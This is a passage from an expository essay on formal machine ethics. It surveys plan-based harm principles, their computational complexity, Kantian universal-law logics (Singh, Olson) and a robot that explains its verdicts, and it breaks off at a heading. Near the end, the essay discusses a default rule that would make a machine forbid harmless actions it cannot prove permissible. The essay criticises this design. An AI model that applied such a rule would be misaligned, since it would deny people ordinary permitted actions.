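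The simplest method, checking each action separately and approving the plan if they all pass, can reject a good plan, because an action that makes things worse at first may be necessary for a much larger benefit. Suppose a robot has to dig up a flower bed, at a utility of −2, to reach and mend a leaking gas pipe, which is worth +10. The digging fails a utilitarian check on its own because a ruined flower bed is worse than an intact one, even though the whole plan has a utility of +8.

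A program that checks each action separately can also approve a harmful plan. If a robot gives a patient two doses of a drug and either dose alone would be fatal, neither is a but-for cause of the death, just as neither the shot nor the poison was. To find the harm, the program has to consider leaving out both doses together.

### States, actions and events

In the planning formalism, a state gives every variable a value, and a fact is a single variable's value, such as "the lever points left". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which may depend on the current state. Some events, which Lindner and colleagues call exogenous actions, happen by themselves at fixed times. As in HERA, each of the agent's actions and each fact has a utility. The plan has a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold in the final state. The goal replaces the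 separate intentions that HERA lists for each action.

In their trolley model, the lever initially points right, towards the five people. The only action is pulling the lever, and the only event is the tram advancing, which happens at times 1 and 2. If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the first advance takes the tram onto the left track and the second kills the person there. The total utilities for pulling the lever and for doing nothing are the same as in HERA's version.

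### Leaving out parts of a plan

Lindner and colleagues define six principles for plans:

- Deontological: no action in the plan has a negative utility.
- Utilitarian: no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
- Do no harm: every bad fact in the final state would still hold there whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
- Asimovian, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics: no alternative plan would avoid any bad fact in the final state.
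- Do no instrumental harm: no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
- Double effect: the plan passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a total utility above zero.

The do-no-harm test can be written with π for the plan, s for its final state, and π′ for any version of the plan in which the agent does nothing at some of the steps. The plan is permissible if, for every fact f:

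- if s ⊨ f and u(f) < 0, then s′ ⊨ f for the final state s′ of every π′.

Leaving out one action may make a later one impossible. In that case the simulation skips the later action too and carries on.

The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever, because the person on the left track would otherwise live. It always permits doing nothing. The Asimovian principle permits neither option in the trolley case, because each death is avoidable by some other plan. It is one of the principles that produce genuine dilemmas.

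A ban on all harm can permit a plan that a ban on instrumental harm forbids, as Lindner and colleagues show with an abstract example. McMahan's case of a person who shoots a murderer's intended victim to save the victim's organs can have the same structure. The victim dies with or without the shot, so do-no-harm permits it. If we keep the shot but delete the death from its effects, the murderer kills the victim a moment later and the organs are lost. The death is therefore a means, and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the shot.

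### The lamp, the candle and the toggle switch

The definition of a means also has to cover deleting several occurrences of an effect together. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room becomes visible. Each action lights the room. If we delete this effect from only one action, the object is still visible, so a test that deleted one occurrence at a time would fail to identify lighting the room as a means to seeing the object.

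Deleting every occurrence fixes this case but fails with a toggle switch, where each press reverses the state of the light. Suppose a robot in a dark room presses the switch to look for something and presses it again on leaving. Its goal is for the room to be dark at the end.

| Effects deleted | Lamp and candle: is the object visible? | Two presses: is the room dark at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
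| First only | yes | no |
| Second only | yes | no |
| Both | no | yes |

Deleting both presses leaves the room dark, so this test would miss that the second press turned the light off. Lindner and colleagues therefore count a fact as a means if deleting *some* set of its occurrences prevents the plan from reaching its goal. They criticise Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's earlier definition of means for planners, sketched in a paper on double effect, for not allowing combinations of actions to be causes.

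Checking subsets makes do-no-harm sensitive to what the agent has already done. If a robot removes a harm and then brings it back, the plan is impermissible, because leaving out the second step would have avoided the harm. That seems right for a robot that pulls a swimmer out of a river and throws him back in. But do-no-harm also forbids a plan in which a doctor connects a dying patient to a ventilator and later disconnects it, while permitting the doctor never to connect the patient. Many medical ethicists see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and withholding it.

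### What the final state leaves out

All these tests except the deontological principle count harm only if it is present in the final state. They therefore allow a robot to injure someone if it heals the injury before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a modeller who objects to this can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

This works for do-no-harm but not for instrumental harm. Suppose the care robot lies to Mr Smith, waits until he has exercised and become healthy, and then confesses. His false belief is gone by the end, so it no longer counts against the plan. We can add a permanent fact, *wasDeceived*, with a negative utility. But deleting that fact alone leaves the false belief in place and Mr Smith still exercises, so *wasDeceived* is not a means. If the act of lying has no negative utility of its own, double effect now permits the lie that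 it forbade in HERA.

The definition of a means has another gap, because it deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. In the trolley model, the advancing tram causes the death, so the death is not among the effects that can be deleted. It therefore could not count as a means even on Thomson's looped track, where the collision saves the five.

The plan version also changes the last condition of double effect by adding up everything in the final state, whereas HERA added up only the direct consequences of an action. If a rescue robot can save only one of ten trapped people, and each survival is worth +1 and each death −1, the final state scores 1 − 9 = −8. Double effect then forbids the rescue because of nine deaths the robot could not prevent. Counting only the facts that the plan changes would avoid this.

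### How hard the checks are

Lindner and colleagues also proved how difficult it is to check a plan against each principle. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem. They usually regard a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

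| Principle | What the checker may have to consider | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | each action once | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | every subset of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | every subset of an effect's occurrences | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | the same subsets | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |
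| Asimovian | every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |

A co-NP-complete problem is among the hardest in the class co-NP, in which every "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. A critic can show that a plan fails do-no-harm by naming the harm and the actions to leave out, and one simulation will confirm it. But there may be no general method for showing that a plan passes that is much better than ruling out the subsets of actions one by one.

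PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A standard example is finding out whether any plan leads to a goal. Under the utilitarian and Asimovian principles, even showing that a plan is impermissible may be hard, because the better plan that would prove it can be far too long to write down. Utilitarianism looked like the simplest principle when an agent had a short list of actions with known results, but it is one of the hardest to apply to plans, because the checker has to compare the final state with every other state the agent could have reached.

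The proof for do-no-harm uses a famous puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Lindner and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a plan:

1. The first actions each set one variable to true. Leaving one out keeps that variable false.
2. The next actions each record whether one clause is satisfied.
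3. Action G achieves the goal and removes an existing harm if every clause is satisfied.
4. Action B brings the harm back.

The full plan always ends in harm. To avoid it, the agent must leave out B and keep a set of variable-setting actions that satisfies every clause. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast checker for do-no-harm would be a fast solver for 3SAT, and most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists. (The published proof misprints the effect of G, which as printed could never remove the harm.)

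### What hardness means for a robot

*On the computational complexity of ethics*, by the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2024), applies this kind of analysis to ethics in general. It explains the analysis with a salad bar where the taste of a combination can't be predicted from its ingredients. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and someone who imagined one per second would need about 34 years to find the best.

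A ten-step plan has 1,023 ways to leave out at least one step, and a computer that simulated a million of them per second would finish in about a millisecond. A 30-step plan has about 1.07 billion, which would take about 18 minutes. A 50-step plan would take more than 35 years.

Stenseke's conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible" applies only to machines that must find the exact answer efficiently in every case. The paper's 2023 preprint lists several reasons why this worst-case hardness need not matter in practice. One is that the inputs may be small. Four possible actions give 15 combinations to evaluate, or 64 if their order matters. Another is that many hard problems are hard only in one part of the input, so a program can solve them quickly when that part stays small.

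The number of actions left out could be such a part for do-no-harm. Checking every way to leave out up to three actions from a 50-step plan takes only 20,875 simulations. Any violation this check finds is real, but it could approve a plan whose harm has four independent causes. Stenseke is wary of approximate answers in ethics because someone has to justify how much error is acceptable. The error here is at least easy to describe. Programs that solve 3SAT also handle many large practical problems even though the worst case is hard, and a programmer could translate the do-no-harm check into a form they accept.

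To find permissible plans, Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, modified A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising partial plans first. His version adds a penalty for each avoidable harm, then fully checks any plan that reaches the goal. It can't discard a partial plan just because it has caused harm, since a later action may undo the harm. To save time, the program stores the states that result from leaving out different actions, instead of simulating each shortened plan from the beginning. But each new action can double the number of stored states.

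It is much easier to choose between plans that have already been proposed. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) ranks plans by the values they satisfy, and proves that comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, while determining whether a better one exists is PSPACE-complete. A robot could therefore pick the best of a dozen candidates without determining whether there is a better plan outside that set.

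All these results assume that the model correctly predicts what each action will do. A household robot with a ten-step plan is more likely to go wrong because of a false prediction than because it has too little computing time.

### Changing contexts and other agents

A plan that was permissible in the afternoon may not be at night, when people want to sleep. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built JUNO, a system that updates a HERA model as the situation changes. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to the model's utilities, goals, background facts and affect relation. JUNO repeatedly observes its surroundings, applies the changes for every context whose condition holds, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible, and performs one of them.

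JUNO also takes a general set of goals from the user instead of a list of goals for each action, because Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty providing such lists. A consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is in this set and the action causes it.

In a simulated smart home, JUNO can turn on the lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the house. The console keeps noisy children quiet. The Kantian version turns it on when a parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because the children benefit from the presents, but not when the parent wants to watch television. The television case has the same structure as Bob's gift of flowers to Alice, and the same remedy would work. If the household added the children's enjoyment to the system's goals, the test would permit the console in both cases.

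Dennis and colleagues then used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to prove a safety property:

- □(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

This means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The property holds for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. But the Kantian test only rules out actions, and on a quiet evening it does not rank turning on the lights above or below evacuating the house. In their tests, the Kantian agent used a utilitarian calculation to choose among the permitted actions, so its guarantee depends on how it makes that choice. The guarantee also concerns what the agent does over time, and does not show that a sequence of individually permissible actions is permissible as a whole.

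Other agents make planning harder still, because the result of a plan depends on what they do. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) describes a robot that shares toys between two children. Its values, in order of priority, are that each child has a toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children have equal numbers of toys. If there is only one toy, the robot gives it to one of the children. If equality were ranked first, it would keep the toy.

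The values are formulas in linear temporal logic, which can refer to the whole course of a plan as well as its end. A rule that Mr Smith must *never* have a false belief would therefore count against the plan to lie and confess later. But these formulas do not distinguish means from side effects, so the rule would also count against a plan that caused him to misunderstand something by accident.

When the robot does not know what the children will do, judging each plan by its worst possible outcome makes all plans look equally bad, because Adam might block every move the robot makes while Beth breaks as many of the rules as she can. Judging by the best possible outcome is too optimistic. If several agents could empty a bin, doing nothing looks as good as emptying it, because someone else might do it.

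Grandi and colleagues suggest that an agent should also consider whether it would be to blame. An agent is passively blameworthy if a value might be violated and the agent could have prevented this by choosing differently. It is actively blameworthy if its plan guarantees the violation. By this standard, the robot has a reason to empty the bin, and a reason not to take toys even if Adam or Beth might take them anyway. Deciding whether an agent is blameworthy in either sense is PSPACE-complete.

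The more recent *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) is meant to reduce the work of writing ethical rules. A user supplies a planning problem and general principles such as privacy, and a language model proposes specific rules. The user edits the rules and ranks their importance from 1 to 5. The system then turns the rules into penalties, which a standard planner counts against any plan that breaks them. The tests of Lindner and colleagues would instead rule such a plan out. In an earlier evaluation of the method, an open model from early 2025 generated code successfully in 82.2% of attempts. Current models may do considerably better.

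### A Kantian test for plans

Nobody appears to have published a version of the Kantian test that judges whole plans using patients and the affect relation. JUNO includes patients but judges one action per cycle. Part of the extension would be straightforward, since a plan could count as treating someone as a means if some fact that affects them is a means to the plan's goal under the subset definition.

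Deciding when a plan treats someone as an end is harder. Suppose a doctor takes Bob's blood, analyses it and then cures him. If each step has its own goal, the goal of the first is to have a sample, which does not in itself benefit Bob. The Kantian test would therefore forbid the first step, even though the whole plan is meant to help him. The flower bed example raised a similar problem, and the solution is again to judge the plan by its overall goal.

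But an overall goal can have unrelated parts. An agent might plan to take Alice's kidney to save Celia and then bring Alice some chocolates, with a goal that includes both Celia's survival and Alice's pleasure. One part of the goal benefits Alice and no part harms her, so she counts as an end and the plan passes the test.

Lindner and colleagues, criticising Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's sketch, pointed out that different actions can contribute to different parts of a goal. A Kantian test could account for this by requiring that people who are used benefit from the same part of the goal that their use serves. Taking the kidney serves only Celia's survival, so the stricter test forbids it. But it also forbids a taxi ride in which the driver's work serves only the passenger's arrival and payment is a separate step, even if the passenger aims at both. The fare plays the same role in the taxi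 plan as the chocolates do in the kidney plan. The driver agreed to the exchange and Alice did not, but the affect relation does not represent agreement.

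## Kant's universal law as a logical test

Kant's formula of universal law tests whether an agent could still will a maxim in a world where everyone acted on it. Unlike every version of the humanity test, it doesn't require anyone to record which people an action affects and whether the action is good or bad for them. The usual example is someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would lend, so the borrower's plan would stop working.

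In this sense, an agent can will something if willing it involves no contradiction, whatever their preferences. Korsgaard points out that everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty, so duty cannot depend on personal taste. The formula appeals to programmers because computers are good at finding contradictions.

### Consistency and background knowledge

Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory ones by checking maxims for consistency. Each action needs two checks because a single maxim can only pass or fail. An action is forbidden if its maxim fails, obligatory if the maxim of omitting it fails, and permissible but not obligatory if both pass.

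Very few maxims contradict themselves. "Everyone who needs money makes a false promise" is consistent, for example. It conflicts with the borrower's plan only if we also assume that lenders would notice and stop lending. Powers saw that the test alone might be vacuous, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims, and proposed adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

Facts about human behaviour also have exceptions. Lenders usually trust a borrower who promises to repay, but not one who has just defaulted on ten loans. A program that reasons from what usually happens therefore needs a non-monotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this. Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) considers three ways to understand the test: as plain deduction from facts, as commonsense reasoning in a non-monotonic logic,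 or as something like belief revision, in which accepting a new belief means giving up old ones that conflict with it. Lindner and Bentzen note that Powers did not work out a formalisation in detail, and in 2018 they still called this an open problem.

### Reasons that everyone could act on

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, wrote a version of the test in the notation of modal logic. They treat the programmer as the agent, so they do not need to settle whether a machine can have maxims of its own. An action plan has the form C ⇒ A, where C is the set of reasons that the agent takes to justify action A. Agent a's plan is generalisable only if

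- ◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent must therefore be able to believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them.

Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would put the watches under glass and install cameras, and I could no longer get away with it. One of my reasons would disappear, so the plan is not generalisable.

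A later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), calls the formula for a particular plan its "test proposition" and treats whether that proposition is true as an empirical question. To evaluate the theft, one could ask shop owners how they would react to widespread stealing. To evaluate a plan to use an ambulance's siren on every trip, one could find out whether drivers would start to ignore sirens. This answers the problem of background knowledge well because it separates the moral principle from facts that people can investigate.

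But the principle depends heavily on the agent's reasons. A reckless thief who doesn't care about getting caught has only one reason to steal a watch, which is that he wants it. That reason would still apply however many security cameras there were, and he would still be physically able to smash the glass, so he may pass the test that the cautious thief fails. Hooker and Kim's separate principle of respect for autonomy covers violence and coercion, but it is not obvious that it would rule out this theft.

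### The test in a proof assistant

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented the formula in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs and can search for them automatically. Singh added the formula as an axiom to a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) had already translated this logic into the higher-order logic that Isabelle uses, and proved the translation sound and complete.

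A maxim in this system is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. The other definitions build on it:

- Agent s *wills* the maxim if, at every possible world where C holds, s does A.
- The maxim is *effective* for s if G comes about exactly when s wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalisable* if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.
- The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalisable.

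This follows Korsgaard's "practical contradiction" interpretation of Kant, on which a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat its purpose. On a rival interpretation, a maxim fails if universal adoption would make the action itself impossible. That rules out false promises, since the practice of promising would die out, but it doesn't rule out killing, which stays possible however many people kill. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. On the practical interpretation, her maxim fails because, if all mothers acted on it, her own mother might have killed her in infancy, and she would not be alive to sleep.

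Singh ran eight tests drawn from the literature on Kant. They require, for example, that obligations not contradict each other, that what binds one person binds everyone, and that the system can prohibit both conventional acts, such as false promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The base logic passed none of the tests, a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. This result is weak evidence for Singh's formalisation, because Singh developed its definitions by checking them against these tests. The tests also don't check whether an innocent maxim is classed as permissible.

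That omission matters because of the condition that a maxim be well-formed. Singh found that the axiom led to inconsistency for maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already include the act and the goal. The condition is meant to exclude them. As printed, it requires the following at every world:

- ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It must therefore be true at every world that the circumstances hold, the goal is unachieved and the agent does not act. The agent therefore never wills the maxim, so "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is trivially true, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim.

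The main demonstration seems to have this problem. Singh sets out to prove that lying is wrong but joking is not, because the goal of a lie requires someone to believe a falsehood and the goal of a joke does not. The proof against lying is supposed to assume that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. But the printed proof cites only the facts that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances hold, not this assumption or the definition of a lie, so the same steps would prohibit a joke. The program also proves that the joke is permissible, so the assumptions behind that proof must contradict each other.

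Something similar happens with Kant's case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argued that the murderer hides his purpose, so deceiving him is lying to a liar. He doesn't realise that you know his plan, so the lie would work even if everyone told it. The program classifies the lie as permissible, but Singh notes that the proof does not use the assumptions about what the murderer believes.

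The error looks fixable. The condition should require only that there is *some* world where the circumstances hold without the goal, and some world where they hold without the act. But someone would then have to redo all the proofs and tests.

### Olson's logic of willing

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), which also uses the practical interpretation. FULL has rules for causing and willing instead of a definition of effectiveness, and a maxim that would defeat itself produces a contradiction in what the agent wills.

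A maxim has the form For(φ, ψ), or "I will φ for ψ", where φ describes an action or omission and ψ is its purpose. A verdict therefore applies to an action done for a purpose. Cutting someone with a knife to kill them and cutting a willing patient to save their life are different maxims and can get different verdicts. Six rules govern the logic:

- **R1.** If φ causes ψ, then φ → ψ.
- **R2.** An agent who wills ψ does not will not-ψ.
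- **R3.** If φ → ψ, an agent who wills φ also wills ψ.
- **R4.** Willing anything at all requires certain facts, such as that the agent is alive.
- **R5.** An agent who acts on For(φ, ψ) does φ and wills ψ.
- **R6.** If an agent acts on For(φ, ψ), then φ causes ψ. The reason is that a rational agent must take the means to bring about the end.

To universalise a maxim, the program replaces names with variables. The agent and anything named in the purpose become "every", and anything named only in the action becomes "some". In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay her. The universal law of her maxim is:

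- ∀x ( Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)) )

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

The test then has three steps. Karli wills the universal law, she wills her own maxim in the same world, and the program looks for a contradiction. With M for the maxim, UL(M) for its universal law, a for the agent and Γ for the background facts, the rule is:

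- Perm(M) if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)), Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

The last part means that no contradiction follows from the statements before it.

### The proof against the false promise

Olson supplies three background facts:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay causes the promiser to have travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

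The universal law and B1 imply that someone makes a false promise. By B3, nobody then believes promises to repay, and by B2, such promises do not produce travel money. Since Karli wills the universal law, R3 implies that she wills this result, including for her own promise to Jan. But she also wills her maxim, so by R6 she wills that her promise does produce the money. R2 rules out willing both, so the maxim is impermissible.

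Each step follows from the rules, but B3 is so strong that the proof does not need the universal law. Karli's own promise is enough:

1. By R5, acting on her maxim includes making a false promise, so by R3 she wills that she makes one.
2. By B3, nobody then believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, her promise does not get her the money, and by R3 she wills this as well.
4. By R6 and R3, she also wills that her promise gets her the money.

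Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, and we have used neither B1 nor the universal law. Karli fails the test because, in the world that B2 and B3 describe, a false promise can never work, even if only one person makes it. In the real world false promises often work, which is why people make them. Kant's objection is that Karli relies on other people not doing what she does, but this proof doesn't depend on what other people do.

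With B3, the test can also forbid honest borrowing. Suppose the background facts include a single false promise by a stranger. By B3, nobody believes any promise to repay, so Karli cannot get the money by promising sincerely. Her honest maxim then leads to the same contradiction.

Olson concedes part of this. Promising survives occasional breaches, which the standard quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express, and Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". A smaller change would be enough for Karli's case. We can replace B3 with the statement that *if everyone who wants travel money makes false promises*, nobody believes promises to repay. The condition is Karli's universal law, so the contradiction appears only when she wills that law. Singh's assumption about trust already had roughly this form. "Most" would still be useful, since lenders would presumably lose trust long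 before every borrower lied.

### Murder and never helping

Olson's other two proofs do need the universal law. In one, Karli murders a rival candidate, Jan, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The background facts are that murdering a rival achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. If everyone acted on the maxim, that person would murder Karli, so murdering Jan would not get her a secure job.

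In the other proof, Karli never helps anyone so that she has time for leisure. The facts are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others. In the universalised world nobody helps Karli, so she wills that she is not alive. By R4 she has to be alive to will anything, so by R3 she also wills that she is alive.

Olson derives a duty to help from this, using the definition that an action is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, so she must help someone *for the sake of leisure*. This is the wrong purpose, because Kant's duty is to make the happiness of others one's end. By R6, the required maxim also implies that helping people causes Karli to have leisure. If a modeller adds the plausible fact that helping does not cause this, the maxim contradicts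 itself and becomes both obligatory and impermissible.

The same definition can make the false promise obligatory. Refraining from a false promise does not cause Karli to have travel money. If we add that fact, the maxim "I will not make a false promise, in order to have travel money" conflicts with R6, so it is impermissible. Making the false promise for travel money is then obligatory, although the earlier proof showed that it is impermissible.

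The underlying problem is that the logic treats a useless means as a moral wrong. A better test would count only contradictions that disappear when we remove the universal law. The maxim of refraining in order to get money fails with or without that law, so it would no longer create an obligation to lie. This change would also require the weaker version of B3, because under the original version the false promise fails even without the law. But Karli would still have to help people for the sake of leisure.

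### Sorting strict duties from wide ones

In the promise and murder cases, the agent wills both that the action causes its purpose and that it does not. Following Kant's commentators, Olson calls this a contradiction in conception and says it produces a strict duty. In the case of never helping, the contradiction is about being alive, which any agent must will. This is a contradiction in the will, which produces a wide duty to help sometimes and to some extent. The result is closer to Kant than Lindner and Bentzen's meritorious principle, which requires the maximum.

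However, the formal definitions depend only on whether each pair of contradictory statements is derivable. FULL includes the usual rules of first-order logic, under which everything follows from a contradiction. If a maxim fails the test, both pairs are derivable, so every impermissible maxim satisfies both definitions. To distinguish the duties, a program would have to examine how a particular proof reached its contradiction.

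Even then, some classifications would be strange. Suppose Karli murders Jan out of hatred, and Jan's death is her only purpose. In the universalised world, people murder anyone they want dead. If somebody wants Karli dead, she would be murdered, but her attack on Jan would still achieve its purpose. She would be willing both to be alive and not to be, and this contradiction gives her only a wide duty to refrain from such murders sometimes. If nobody wants her dead, no contradiction follows. Olson notes that philosophers disagree about murder, and that Barbara Herman argues it is a contradiction in the will. Whoever is right, a duty not to murder should leave no latitude about when to follow it.

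### How to describe a maxim

All these systems start from a maxim that someone has already written. Olson calls this a "sincere limitation", because a true but badly chosen description of an act can change the verdict. Karli's murder of Jan could also be described as destroying a collection of cells, and that maxim might pass the test. Olson reports that Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description probably itself takes moral judgement. If so, whoever writes the maxim has already made part of the moral judgement that the program was supposed to make.

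An agent can also tailor a maxim so that it applies to almost nobody. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". The few people called John Doe could all follow it without damaging anyone's trust. Singh replies that a name is not a morally relevant circumstance but acknowledges that the system cannot determine which circumstances are relevant.

Hooker and Kim try to prevent tailoring by requiring an action plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. They describe an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss and the traffic is heavy. Few drivers are in that position, so the plan seems generalisable. But if he would also use the siren when running late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. If all ambulance drivers acted for that reason, the city would crack down on the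 practice, so the plan is not generalisable.

This rule is sensible, and a program can apply it by checking what the driver would do in other situations. But it doesn't help with a driver who really would misuse the siren only for meetings with his boss. His narrow plan accurately describes his reasoning, so he passes, while a driver who would misuse the siren in other situations too fails.

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to avoid tailoring, and turns names into variables so that a law cannot mention individuals such as John Doe. But the wording of the purpose still matters, even in Olson's own murder case, where Karli's purpose is to be hired *over Jan*. Because the purpose names Jan, people under the universal law murder whichever rivals they want to beat, and Karli is one of those rivals. If her purpose is instead to hold the job securely, only the action names Jan, and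 the law becomes "everyone who wants to hold a job securely murders *someone*". The proof then fails because it no longer follows that anyone murders Karli.

### Not permitted unless shown

Olson adds a seemingly prudent default rule that a maxim is impermissible if the program cannot prove it permissible. But permissibility is harder to prove than impermissibility. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if one exists, but it may go on forever if none does. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set implies a contradiction.

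A machine that followed the default could therefore forbid harmless actions because it ran out of time. It could also report duties that do not exist. Suppose it considered walking to the shop for bread and staying at home for the same purpose, and could not show that either was permissible. It would call both impermissible, and by Olson's definition both would then be obligatory. In small cases, a program can avoid this by building a miniature world in which all the statements are true, which shows that they are consistent. Singh used a tool called Nitpick to do this.

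The default does not help when background facts are missing. If no background facts are listed, Karli's false promise leads to no contradiction, and a program could prove it permissible. Powers worried about this vacuity. A proof assistant such as Isabelle can search for proofs automatically, but someone still has to choose the premises.

### Background facts and the affect relation

In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the false promise, the affect relation records that the loan is bad for Alice, and the verdict follows from that entry and Bob's goal. Olson's proof has no such entry and depends mostly on claims about trust, which are easier to correct. Anyone who studies lenders can discover that B3 is false, but Lindner and Bentzen could not learn from any study of patients in pain whether death can benefit the person who dies.

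The universal law also gives better verdicts than the humanity test in some of the difficult cases. It permits giving flowers to one person to please another, or taking a taxi just to reach a destination, because both would still work if everyone did them. Given suitable facts about trust, it can also condemn the care robot's lie to Mr Smith, which the humanity test permits because he benefits. If carers always told such lies, patients would stop believing them.

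Because R3 makes agents will everything that follows from what they do, FULL cannot treat a foreseen death as a mere side effect. In the earlier example, a soldier jumps on a grenade to save others. If we add that the jump will be fatal, the soldier wills not to be alive, by R5 and R3, and also wills to be alive, by R4 and R3. The test therefore forbids the sacrifice before anyone universalises it. Since the rules contain no times, being alive when deciding to jump and dead afterwards counts as a contradiction.

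## A robot that explains its verdicts, and experiments on how people judge

A proof in Singh's or Olson's logic shows each step from the premises to the verdict. HERA at first returned only a yes or a no, but its developers wanted a robot that could defend its judgements in conversation. That robot is IMMANUEL, a 3D-printed head that moves its eyes, neck and jaw and speaks through text-to-speech software. In the planned design, one component turns a described situation into a causal agency model. Other components apply the ethical principles, work out reasons for the verdict and determine how to word them.

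Lindner and colleagues gave three arguments for using several principles in IMMANUEL instead of one. An action that satisfies several principles may be acceptable to more people. When the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask people what they think. Designers can also give different robots different moral personalities. The first two depend partly on how people react, which experiments can test.

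### Three kinds of reason

Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, added the explanations. The program looks for the parts of a principle's logical formula that settled the verdict. Their example is a trolley case with one person on each track:

- death1 := not pull
- death2 := pull

They use a do-no-harm principle, which permits an action if it causes nothing bad. Suppose the bystander refrains, so that person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Refraining is permissible if both of these conditions hold:

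- (a) Person 1's death is not bad, or refraining does not cause it.
- (b) Person 2's survival is not bad, or refraining does not cause it.

A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Logicians call it a prime implicant of the formula. We get one by choosing one half of (a) and one half of (b), which gives four:

1. Refraining causes neither the death nor the survival.
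2. Refraining does not cause the death, and the survival is not bad.
3. The death is not bad, and refraining does not cause the survival.
4. Neither the death nor the survival is bad.

(The published versions of the last two contain misprints.) The model lists person 1's death as bad, so only the first two are true, and the robot can cite either.

A *necessary reason*, or prime implicate, is a smallest condition whose failure would reverse the verdict. Here, the necessary reasons are (a) and (b). The program shortens (a) to "refraining does not cause the death" because the other half is false in the model. It leaves (b) whole because both halves are true, and both would have to become false before refraining became impermissible.

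The third kind is a *necessary part of a sufficient reason*. Lindner and Möllney adapted it from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that what we call a cause is usually an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For each necessary reason, the program checks whether a single sufficient reason contains all of it. "Refraining does not cause the death" passes this check, but condition (b) fails because no sufficient reason contains both of its halves. The robot therefore says that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1.

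The program computes all this with a SAT solver, which finds the combinations of facts that make a formula true. It discards impossible combinations, such as an outcome that is both good and bad, and removes facts from the rest until no more can be removed. To find necessary reasons, it does the same with the negated formula and then negates the results. It explains forbidden actions in the same way. For example, pulling the lever is impermissible because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it.

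These explanations are faithful to the model, but they depend on its conventions, such as leaving refraining out of the equations. If the modellers had written *death1 := refrain*, the robot would have called refraining impermissible and given the death as its reason. A user who hears only the explanation cannot tell that it depends on this choice.

### When either death would be enough

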